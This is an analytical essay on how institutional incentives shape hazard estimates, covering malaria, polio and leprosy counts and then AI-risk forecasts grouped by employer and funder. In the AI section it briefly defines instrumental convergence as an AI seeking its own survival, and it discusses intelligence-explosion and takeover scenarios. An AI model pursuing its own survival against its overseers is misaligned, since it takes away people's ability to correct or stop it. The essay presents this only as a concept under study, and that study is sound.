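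The public also found the new programme vague. In 1964 the foundation left arthritis to another charity, and in 1965, once it had narrowed its work to birth defects, donations rose for the first time in a decade. They did not return to the 1954 figure until the 1980s, when consumer prices were at least three times as high, although Baghdady and Maddock call the recovery rapid. The organisation's revenue of $244 million in about 2007 was worth roughly half of the 1954 donations after inflation.

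The charity has since added premature birth to its mission. In 2003 it set a target of cutting the rate of premature births by at least 15% by 2010, and it later extended the campaign to 2020. Its official history, dated August 2010, still described the rate as climbing, although the National Center for Health Statistics had reported that May that the rate fell from 12.8% in 2006 to 12.3% in 2008. The passage may just be old text that nobody updated. But the error made the current hazard look worse, so a charity would have little incentive to notice it.

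### Malaria in the American South

CDC, which now collects the national HIV counts, began in 1946 as the Communicable Disease Center. It grew out of a wartime office that had kept malaria away from military bases in the South. In July 1947 it joined 13 states in a five-year programme to end malaria in the United States, mainly by spraying the insides of rural homes with the insecticide DDT.

Malaria had been declining for more than a decade by then. According to *Malaria and Lyme disease*, deaths from it in the affected states fell from 45 to 3 per 100,000 people between the mid-1930s and 1945. Surveys found the parasite in 5.8% of schoolchildren in 1932 and 0.21% in 1942.

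In a 1947 lecture, CDC's deputy head, Justin Andrews, asked outright whether it would be wiser to stop all organised work against malaria as an unjustified expense. He attributed malaria's decline to several causes, including household insecticides, migration to cities and the growth of cattle herds, which gave mosquitoes something else to bite. He doubted that the government's drainage projects had been the main reason.

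Andrews still recommended carrying on. He argued that an economic depression could send people back to decaying farmhouses without money for insecticide, allowing malaria to return, and that eliminating the disease while it was rare would prevent this. The argument is reasonable, but it also supported CDC's largest programme, and it was more persuasive if malaria looked almost beaten than if it looked common.

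### Checking the malaria reports

Andrews had also believed since the late 1930s that "where reported malaria is investigated, it tends to disappear". CDC staff tested this from 1947 by going back to the doctors and patients behind the reports, as Quinby describes in *Epidemiological Appraisal of Malaria Morbidity and Mortality in Five Southern States*.

In the early results, the doctors' blood slides confirmed none of the 1,162 cases that two Alabama counties had reported, which made up more than two thirds of the state's total. Alabama withdrew all but an estimated 60 cases from its official count. One county in Arkansas had reported 368 cases, and after an investigation confirmed none of them, the reports practically stopped.

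From January 1948, staff in four states checked individual cases:

| State | Cases reported | Cases checked | Confirmed in an approved laboratory | Unconfirmed but plausible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina | 4,058 | 548 | 18 | 86 |
| Alabama | 429 | 196 | 42 | 105 |
| Mississippi | 170 | 145 | 55 | 24 |
| Georgia | 158 | 153 | 65 | 10 |

Laboratories had confirmed 17% of the cases that staff checked. That figure is too high for the reports as a whole, because staff checked only a small share of those from South Carolina, which had by far the most reports and the least reliable ones. If the unchecked cases in each state were like the checked ones, laboratories would have confirmed about 7% of all 4,815, and about 26% would have been either confirmed or plausible. Staff thought that 115 of the 180 confirmed cases were infections acquired abroad and 59 were acquired in the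 United States.

An unconfirmed case may still have been malaria, and staff judged most cases from the patient's history alone. But blood surveys in the counties with the most reports found no malaria either, and Arkansas's state laboratory found none in at least 2,000 slides.

Quinby blamed most of the false reports on a card system that let doctors report cases without naming the patients, which led to all sorts of unexplained fevers being reported as malaria. Counties also had a possible financial motive for reporting malaria, much as health departments do under the HIV grant formulas. CDC selected counties for spraying mainly by their past malaria deaths, but current cases could help a county qualify, and the spraying was popular because it also killed houseflies. Nobody seems to have tested whether this motive affected the reports.

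In *Malaria eradication in the United States*, Andrews, Quinby and Langmuir (1950) applied the same doubts to the national figures. Reported cases had fallen from 62,763 in 1945 to 4,241 in 1949, but many had no laboratory confirmation. They concluded that malaria had nearly vanished, and asked for more data before anyone called it eradicated. All three worked for CDC, where Alexander Langmuir was the new head of epidemiology. Malaria took the largest share of CDC's budget, so reporting that the disease had nearly vanished went against the agency's interest.

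CDC made the same admission officially in its report for 1949–50, which described malaria as "grossly overreported" and new infections within the country as rare. The agency was still doing the work that its earlier estimate had justified. It helped to spray houses 842,509 times that year, down from 1.36 million two years earlier.

### How much DDT contributed

The historian Margaret Humphreys titled her 1996 article on the DDT programme *Kicking a Dying Dog*. In a later book, she argued that malaria declined because poor farm workers left the countryside in the 1930s, so mosquitoes had fewer infected people to bite.

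Daniel Sledge and George Mohler dispute the role of migration. In *Eliminating Malaria in the American South* (2013), they studied Alabama's counties in the 1930s and credited drainage and local health departments instead. Both explanations concern the years before house spraying with DDT began in 1945. The death rate had already fallen by 93% by then, so DDT can't have caused most of the decline.

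The spraying may still have completed the elimination of malaria. The disease had returned every five to seven years before, and hundreds of thousands of soldiers had caught it overseas. Between 1946 and 1949, CDC's inspectors found that 98.7% of sprayed houses were free of the mosquito that carried malaria, against 84% of unsprayed ones. The spray clearly worked on mosquitoes, but it is harder to say whether malaria would have come back without it, because the inspectors did not count infections.

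CDC's *The History of Malaria, an Ancient Disease* makes the programme look more decisive than the agency's own staff thought it was. It gives 15,000 reported cases in 1947 and 2,000 in 1950, without mentioning that some of the fall came from staff weeding out false reports during those years. An agency that wants credit for ending a hazard benefits from a high starting figure, even if it was honest about that figure at the time.

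The success of DDT encouraged WHO to propose eradicating malaria worldwide in 1955. The campaign left out most of sub-Saharan Africa. Mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticides, and donors were reluctant to keep paying. In India and Sri Lanka, cases fell sharply and then rose again after the work stopped. The planners had overestimated how easily they could end malaria, though not how large a hazard it was. WHO eventually abandoned the campaign, and most national programmes now aim to reduce malaria instead.

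### How CDC outlived malaria

As malaria disappeared, CDC's staff fell from about 1,800 to 1,500 in a year, which it attributed largely to the move away from spraying. It also had less money for that work. *Elimination of Malaria in the United States (1947 — 1951)* reports that CDC's part in the operations was over by 1952. The programme had lasted about as long as its planners intended.

CDC (1996) credits Langmuir with discovering that malaria was gone. Quinby's account shows that the checks began two years before Langmuir arrived in 1949, but Langmuir did the most to use them to give the agency a new purpose. D. A. Henderson, a former student of Langmuir's, recalled in an article on My Hero that the finding was "a great blow" to those running the malaria programme, and that Langmuir used the money to set up an organisation to fight real epidemics.

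The new organisation was the Epidemic Intelligence Service, which began training doctors to investigate outbreaks in 1951. The Korean War had made officials afraid of germ warfare, and Langmuir saw a chance to train people who could watch for an attack while they dealt with ordinary disease. So CDC partly replaced a vanishing hazard with one that was even harder to measure. The doctors proved useful even without a germ attack. In 1955 CDC investigated polio cases among children who had received Salk's vaccine and traced them to contaminated batches from one laboratory, and in 1957 it tracked an influenza epidemic.

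According to CDC's own history, these two crises ensured the agency's survival, which had been uncertain for most of the decade. The agency then grew by taking over programmes on tuberculosis, venereal disease, immunisation and quarantine from other parts of the government.

CDC also encouraged states to widen the purpose of their laws on reservoirs and ponds, which many had justified almost entirely by the need to prevent malaria. In 1950 it recommended that states rewrite these laws to protect public health in general, since mosquitoes might carry other diseases, and South Carolina and Virginia did. This kept the rules in force after the original reason for them had gone, but CDC was open about the new reason, and it was a real one, because mosquitoes in the western states were suspected carriers of encephalitis.

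### Thirty years of polio deadlines

The March of Dimes moved on because Americans had a vaccine that worked. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the worldwide campaign, has had vaccines since it began in 1988 but has not finished. These are the dates in its successive plans for wild polio, as opposed to outbreaks that descend from the live virus in one of the vaccines:

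| Plan | Target for wild polio |
| --- | --- |
| 1988 resolution | Eradicated by 2000 |
| 2001–2005 | Spread stopped by the end of 2002 |
| 2004–2008 | Spread stopped by 2005 |
| 2010–2012 | Spread stopped by the end of 2012 |
| 2013–2018 | Spread stopped by the end of 2014 |
| 2019–2023 | Certified as eradicated by 2023 |
| 2022–2026 | Spread stopped by the end of 2023 |
| Extension to 2029 | Certified as eradicated by the end of 2027 |

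The 2029 deadline is for ending outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio. Wild polio was still spreading in 2025, so the original eradication target was at least 25 years too early.

In every case, the campaign expected polio to end too soon and so forecast too little future polio. People usually accuse hazard agencies of exaggerating the danger, but these errors fit the other incentive described earlier, which is to present a danger as almost beaten.

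The first polio deadlines were defensible. Cases fell from an estimated 350,000 in 1988 to fewer than 500 reported in 2001, and anyone who extended that trend would have expected polio to end within a few years. But the decline then stopped, and the campaign counted between about 650 and 2,000 wild cases every year from 2002 to 2011. The 2010 plan still allowed less than three years to finish. The later deadlines are harder to excuse than the first because the campaign kept setting optimistic dates after years of contrary evidence, whereas the HIV estimates came down once household surveys contradicted them.

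A target can differ from a forecast. A planner might privately put the chance of success by 2012 at 20% and still choose that date, because health ministers and vaccinators work harder when a deadline is close. Donors who see only the date can't tell whether the planner chose it strategically or was sincerely too hopeful. The campaign could have shown them by publishing a probability next to each date, just as the State Department wanted to separate the probable number of Soviet missiles from the largest possible number.

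### What depended on polio money

GPEI lasted long enough for other parts of the health system to rely on it. Its money helped pay for routine vaccination, laboratories, responses to other outbreaks and humanitarian relief. In 2016 GPEI created a board to monitor "transition", the plan for preserving these services or handing them to governments when polio ends. The Polio Transition Independent Monitoring Board's *The lost art of future-proofing* (2025) recalls an early warning that a badly managed transition could do more damage than polio.

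The plan originally assumed that eradication would come before transition, so each missed deadline gave governments a reason to put off the handover. By early 2025, only seven of the 21 priority countries had reported a completed plan, and several of those acknowledged that their governments had taken little ownership of it. Several plans dated from 2021. The board called the whole effort "strong on analysis and weak in execution". Progress depended more on the availability of money than on a country's growing ability to do the work.

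It also found the kind of career interests that critics of hazard agencies describe. Many polio staff thought that moving into general health services would limit their careers. In several countries, people saw transition mainly as a threat to jobs. Government ministers liked polio campaigns because the public could see them, while routine disease monitoring brought ministers few headlines.

People whose jobs depend on the polio campaign have a reason to keep it going. If that had shaped the official forecasts, we might expect warnings that polio would last for decades, but officials kept promising a quick end in their plans. Perhaps the staff who worried about their jobs had no say in the deadlines, or perhaps a campaign can only keep its donors by telling them that the next few years will be the last. The board also has a reason to prolong the transition, since it would have nothing to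 monitor after a successful one, but its main complaint is that the transition is going too slowly.

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) is now losing funding before it has met its target. In October 2025 it expected to lose 40% of its 2026 budget. The cut turned out to be 30%, GPEI said in a 2026 statement. It made the statement after the United Kingdom, which had given more than $1.75 billion, announced that it planned to end its funding. GPEI said it had scaled back its work, especially on surveillance and outbreaks.

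In that statement GPEI described the world as on the brink of ending polio and warned that, without sustained support, polio could surge again worldwide. Both can be true, because a nearly eradicated disease can still spread quickly among unvaccinated children. But together they support more funding whatever happens, since a fall in cases can be taken as a sign that success is near and a rise as a sign that the cuts were a mistake. GPEI could make the warning testable by publishing how many cases it expects with the smaller budget.

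### When the searching stops

Cutting surveillance creates a further problem, because reported cases can fall when nobody is looking for them. This probably happened with leprosy.

In 1991 WHO's member states resolved to eliminate leprosy "as a public health problem" by 2000. They defined this as fewer than one registered patient per 10,000 people, or about 600,000 patients in a world of six billion. Patients stay on the register only while they are in treatment, so shortening treatment shrinks the register. If doctors find 600,000 new patients a year and treat each one for two years, the register holds 1.2 million people. If they treat each one for only one year, it holds 600,000, which is roughly the target, even though people are catching leprosy as often as before. In the late 1990s WHO cut the recommended treatment for the more serious form from two years to one. It announced that the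 world as a whole had met the target by the end of 2000. India, which had most of the world's patients, missed that date and announced at the end of 2005 that it had met the target.

WHO's annual count of new leprosy patients fell from about 763,000 in 2001 to about 299,000 in 2005, mostly because of a drop in India. A true fall of 61% in four years is very hard to believe, because leprosy usually takes several years to cause symptoms and can take twenty. Even if all infection had stopped in 2001, new patients would have kept appearing for a long time. After 2005 the count declined far more slowly, and it was still about 200,000 in 2019.

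A better explanation is that India had stopped much of its door-to-door searching and moved leprosy work from specialists into general clinics, which mostly waited for patients to come to them. Some of the fall was a proper correction, as with American malaria, because officials also removed wrong diagnoses and duplicate registrations. But when India resumed door-to-door searches in 2016, it found more than 30,000 new patients within weeks.

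Cairns Smith and colleagues (2015) estimated in *The Missing Millions* that health services had missed more than two million leprosy patients by 2012. The estimate depends on how fast they assumed leprosy was really declining, and some of them worked for leprosy charities, which gain from a higher count. The patients found in 2016 are stronger evidence because they were actually diagnosed.

Malaria reports in the American South collapsed when officials checked them, while leprosy reports in India fell when officials stopped searching for cases. Readers can tell such declines apart only if they know how hard officials were looking. For polio, they can check how many children are reported with sudden paralysis from other causes. A working surveillance system should find at least one such case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. If these reports fall along with polio reports after the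 2026 cuts, the decline in polio reports shouldn't count as success.

### The cases compared

| Body and hazard | Kept its money? | Changed its purpose? | Overstated the original hazard? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March of Dimes, polio in the United States | Not at first; donations fell for ten years, then recovered | Yes, to birth defects and later premature birth | No sign of it after the vaccine |
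| CDC, malaria in the United States | Lost staff and malaria funds, then grew through other work | Yes, to surveillance and outbreaks of all kinds | Official counts were far too high, but its own staff exposed this |
| WHO, malaria worldwide | Had trouble keeping donors for the campaign | Yes, from eradication to control | No; planners were too hopeful about ending it |
| GPEI, polio worldwide | Yes, for decades after its first deadline, until the recent cuts | Not yet; the handover is slow | No; it repeatedly forecast too early an end |
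| WHO and India, leprosy | India cut back specialised searching | Partly; leprosy work moved into general clinics | No; later counts were probably too low |

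## Forecasts of AI risk compared by the forecaster's employer, funder and field

An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so nobody can check forecasts of one the way officials could check malaria and leprosy counts, by going back to the patients. Critics therefore tend to judge the forecasters by who pays them. Some forecasters have a financial reason to overstate the risk, and others have one to understate it.

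The forecasters also answered different questions. Some estimated the chance of human extinction, while others estimated the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity or does $100 billion of damage. A gap between two groups' forecasts means little unless both groups answered the same question.

### Who assesses AI risk and who pays them

| Assessor | Main source of money | Forecast that would serve it |
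| --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | Investors and customers | Low risk from current products; for future ones, either low risk or enough to suggest great power |
| Institutes that study catastrophic AI risk | Philanthropic donors | High risk that more research could reduce |
| Governments | Taxpayers | Low for a ministry that wants AI investment, high for an office that exists to control AI |
| Universities | Public grants, fees, sometimes companies | Low for a laboratory that builds AI, high for a department that studies its harms |
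| Forecasting groups | Donors and clients | Any forecast that makes skilled human forecasters look necessary |

The most prominent donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Open Philanthropy, which has a known view on AI risk, has paid for much of the evidence about what other people believe, including AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers and the longest recorded argument between worried experts and sceptics.

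AI companies have mixed interests. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One of them, a startup founder, said that the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to manage investors' expectations. Investors want a product that is safe to sell, but they may also like to hear that the next product could change the world.

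Forecasters also have interests to protect. Good Judgment sells the predictions of *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it disputes another group's summary of how soon AI will forecast better than superforecasters, and argues for combining the two. It may be right, but it would lose business if customers could rely on AI alone.

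### Alarm for money and complacency for money

Critics can make a serious case that the institutes raise alarm for money. A few donors who think AI may kill everyone fund the jobs, fellowships and surveys on that question. People who share the donors' belief apply for the jobs and fellowships. Anyone who later decides that the risk is tiny loses a career and perhaps a circle of friends. The evidence is also ambiguous, and Kunda would expect motivated reasoning to be strongest in such cases.

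Defenders answer that people worried about AI before there was funding for it, and that many who receive no such funding worry too. In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs ever better AI. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. This is a good answer to the claim that donors invented the concern, but it doesn't address whether they raised estimates of the risk, for example from 5% to 20%.

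The financial incentives for complacency are much larger than those for alarm. Staff at AI companies often own shares that would lose value if the company had to stop releasing models. University researchers may depend on the same companies for computing power and for their students' jobs. Researchers who help build AI also find it more comfortable to put the chance of catastrophe at 2% than at 25%, because at 25% they would have to explain why they were still doing the work.

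However, some of the people with the most to gain have published high estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. It also quotes warnings by Altman and by Elon Musk of xAI. Critics usually reply that companies benefit from high estimates because people assume a frightening product is powerful. By that reasoning, any company's estimate would look self-serving, whether high or low.

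Both accusations can be tested if the groups to be compared are named in advance. If money from safety donors leads people to overstate AI risk, those who depend on it should give higher estimates than similar people who don't. If company money leads people to understate the risk, researchers in industry should give lower estimates than those in universities.

### What AI researchers say, by employer

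In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people, or 15%, replied. Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the other. The means were higher, between 14% and 19%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

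| Group | Median chance of extinction or similar |
| --- | --- |
| Works in industry | 5% |
| Works in academia | 5% |
| First degree in North America or Europe | 5% |
| First degree in Asia | 10% |
| Had thought little about the question | 5% |
| Had thought a lot about it | 9% |

This result doesn't support the charge of complacency, since respondents at the two kinds of employer gave the same median forecast. Forecasts differed more by where people had studied than by where they worked. However, "industry" is a broad category, and many of these respondents probably worked for companies that don't build the most advanced models. Equal medians could also hide two opposite effects, for instance if less worried people are more likely to join companies but become more worried once they see the work.

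People who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher estimates. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, thinking may improve a forecast, but worried people may also think more. One table in their paper reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. The table must contain a mistake, because another one gives both groups a median of 5% on the same question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%.

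The series also offers a rough check for drift. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, a year in which public attention to AI risk rose sharply. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 to 2047. Few of these researchers are funded by safety grants, so their stable median doesn't show that forecasts by people who are would be equally stable. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the results as still to come.

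### The dispute over the survey's money and wording

Several AI researchers have objected to how the AI Impacts survey asked about extinction and to who funded it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, says he declined to answer after reading the questions. He thought many of them took a "doomer" perspective and asked people to assume that superhuman AI would exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took the survey and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone.

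AI Impacts has a strong reply to the suspicion that people worried about AI were more likely to take its survey. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents could collect $50 whatever their views. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the later questions. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had barely thought about the subject had the same median forecast as everyone else.

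Its reply about funding is weaker. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. But if surveys about extinction are easier to fund than surveys about other worries, donors influence which estimates get produced without asking anyone to change one. The flood office in the earlier example similarly selects which numbers appear by publishing only its worst storm.

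Question wording is at least as plausible a source of bias as funding. Grace and colleagues cite research by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were far lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may be less suggestible, but no gap between employers in any of these surveys is nearly that large.

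In mid-2024, for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers who had published AI papers to name the one thing about AI that most worried them. The team deliberately did not ask for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk, which the team presents as a corrective to the AI safety field. This is compatible with AI Impacts' figures, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misuse that is happening now. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Adding the separate categories "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" brings the total to as much as 10%, about level with malicious use, the most common worry.

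The two teams also disagree about the London survey's response rate, which O'Donovan and colleagues report as 7.6% and AI Impacts as 4%. O'Donovan's team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey (7.6%) and 5,318 finished it (5.3%). The analysis used 4,260 responses (4.3%). AI Impacts' figure is the better one to compare with the 15% response rate of its own survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the rival survey. O'Donovan's group also has interests, since its members work in a department that studies science and society, and they conclude that the field needs more qualitative research and public dialogue. Neither group's interests make its survey wrong.

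The London results give the charge of complacency a little support, since researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which would be surprising if they were protecting sales.

### Full-time safety researchers

Neither large survey reports separate results for people who work on AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, does. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

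| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff held similar views on how dangerous AI is, while safety researchers' views differed from both. Industry staff were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

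The sample is tiny, however. All nine averages that Field gives for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so they probably come from only seven people. The industry averages likewise fit a group of fourteen. Most of the safety researchers came from a summer fellowship in Cambridge that also paid for the study. Summer fellows have had little time for a job to change their minds, so they were probably already concerned when they applied.

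Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. In the survey, 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would also seek things like its own survival. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some people will also have learned the term because they were already worried. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four articles, one of which avoided the subject of catastrophic risk. Respondents' opinions barely changed, whichever article they read.

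In the later interviews, Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than researchers at the leading companies. This goes against the complacency charge, since an intelligence explosion is one of the main routes to catastrophe in this literature. Company researchers may be less sceptical because they see stronger models than outsiders do, because people who believe in an intelligence explosion join such companies, or because the belief makes their work more important. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, and found ten of the 25 through personal networks and recommendations, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

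### Superforecasters against worried experts

The widest gaps are between specialists in AI risk and superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast dangers including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. Longterm Wiki gives the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

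*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's later, more intensive attempt to find out why people disagreed. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, 11 people who were very worried about AI debated 11 who weren't. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

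The participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

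Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, and they agreed on more than a reader would expect from the headline numbers. The worried group put the chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 at 88%, and the sceptics put it at 90%. The worried group's median probability for a range of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the dispute was about speed. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

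The two groups also started from different comparisons, the sceptics from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and the worried from the fate of other large mammals once humans arrived. FRI mentions motivated thinking as one possible reason why neither side moved much, but it didn't test this. Reputation could be a motive as well as money. A superforecaster who has built a reputation on calm forecasts may be as reluctant to say 20% as a safety researcher is to say 0.1%.

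FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so these figures don't represent the views of AI experts and superforecasters in general. Random samples of the two groups would have disagreed less, as the groups did in the tournament.

### How the two sides have scored so far

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI gives the probability that each group had assigned to four results in AI that later happened:

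| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. If experts exaggerate AI's power because their funding depends on it, they should have overestimated its progress. AI researchers underestimated it too. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human help. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI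 in November 2026, about three years after the survey.

The experts' better score on AI is only modest evidence for their view of the danger. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, and there their optimism made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. These may have been different experts, but specialists who expect their own technology to advance quickly will forecast more accurately in a fast-moving field than in a slow one, much as the American Army's expectations about Soviet missiles happened to match the facts in 1961.

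Across all 38 resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views of existential risk.

### FRI's newer panel

FRI now surveys experts repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks responded. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that forecasts did not differ systematically between these professions. Those early waves mostly covered AI's capabilities and economic effects, so they don't directly test either accusation about risk.

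The May and June 2026 wave included questions about risk, and superforecasters no longer look less worried than the other groups on every question. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of the chance that by 2050 AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put it at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%.

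The same experts gave much lower figures for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median probability of one by 2100 was 2% if AI improves slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it improves rapidly. An expert's view of how fast AI will improve can therefore change their risk estimate fivefold, far more than the difference between industry and academia in AI Impacts' survey.

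Another panel of experts seems far more alarmed than LEAP's. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In a business-as-usual scenario, the experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be at least 85%. LEAP's experts gave no more than a one-in-four chance that an event with a threshold of only 50 deaths would happen by 2031.

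Money probably doesn't explain this difference. Saeri and colleagues disclose that some of their panellists may have worked for organisations with commercial or policy interests, but LEAP's panel includes such people too. A more likely cause is that people who consider two dozen dangers one at a time usually arrive at a larger total than people who consider them all at once.

### Warnings that might cost something

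A company that warns about its own product seems to be speaking against its own interest, and there were many such warnings in 2026. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees who own shares would lose money if their company couldn't release its best models, so the report is better evidence of sincere concern than a similar remark from a competitor would be. But "many" is imprecise, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

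The leaders' warnings are harder to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would make frontier companies assess risks, allow outside testing and perhaps wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to benefit themselves.

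Rules can help the companies that ask for them, since a large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a small rival can't. Amodei's plan fits this pattern only in part, because it applies to frontier companies and so spares most small ones. A compulsory wait would slow down whoever is ahead, but it could also protect their lead if competitors have to wait too. Amodei opposes a general pause, which would probably hurt Anthropic much more. The plan is consistent with sincere worry, self-interest or both, so it is weak evidence about whether Amodei's estimate of the risk is honest.

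A company that withholds a model gives up sales, but it may also profit from keeping the model private, so the decision may not be stronger evidence of danger than a speech. Some of LEAP's panellists took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. But half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models that speed up AI research to themselves anyway. The most common reasons were to stay ahead of competitors and to save scarce computing power for the companies' own work.

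Some groups have published or funded results that work against their own interests, though probably not by much. AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy would both gain from alarm about AI. But AI Impacts reported the fall in its respondents' mean estimate of extremely bad outcomes, and Open Philanthropy funded the study in which sceptics put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, a number that critics of AI safety can now quote. FRI, whose leaders include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made superforecasters famous, reported that superforecasters had done worse than experts on AI.

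The AI Futures Project had more to lose by moving its forecast to later dates, because its best-known work, *AI 2027*, has a year in its title. That scenario, published in 2025, has AI taking over AI research within about two years. The group moved its forecast later anyway, then moved it back. The references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) list its November 2026 update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The group's interest in an early date was presumably the same throughout, so interest alone can't explain why its forecast moved both ways. However, these were forecasts of timing, and a forecaster can expect AI to advance later without expecting it to be safer.

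### How much of the gap is selection, employment or knowledge

Selection can produce very large gaps between groups' forecasts even without a financial incentive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of attendees at a Harvard University event about AI risk. Before the event began, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers on a very similar question. Some of that difference may come from the wording and from the two years between the surveys, but the attendees were not being paid to worry about AI. The summer fellows in Field's survey also seem to have been worried before they had jobs to protect.

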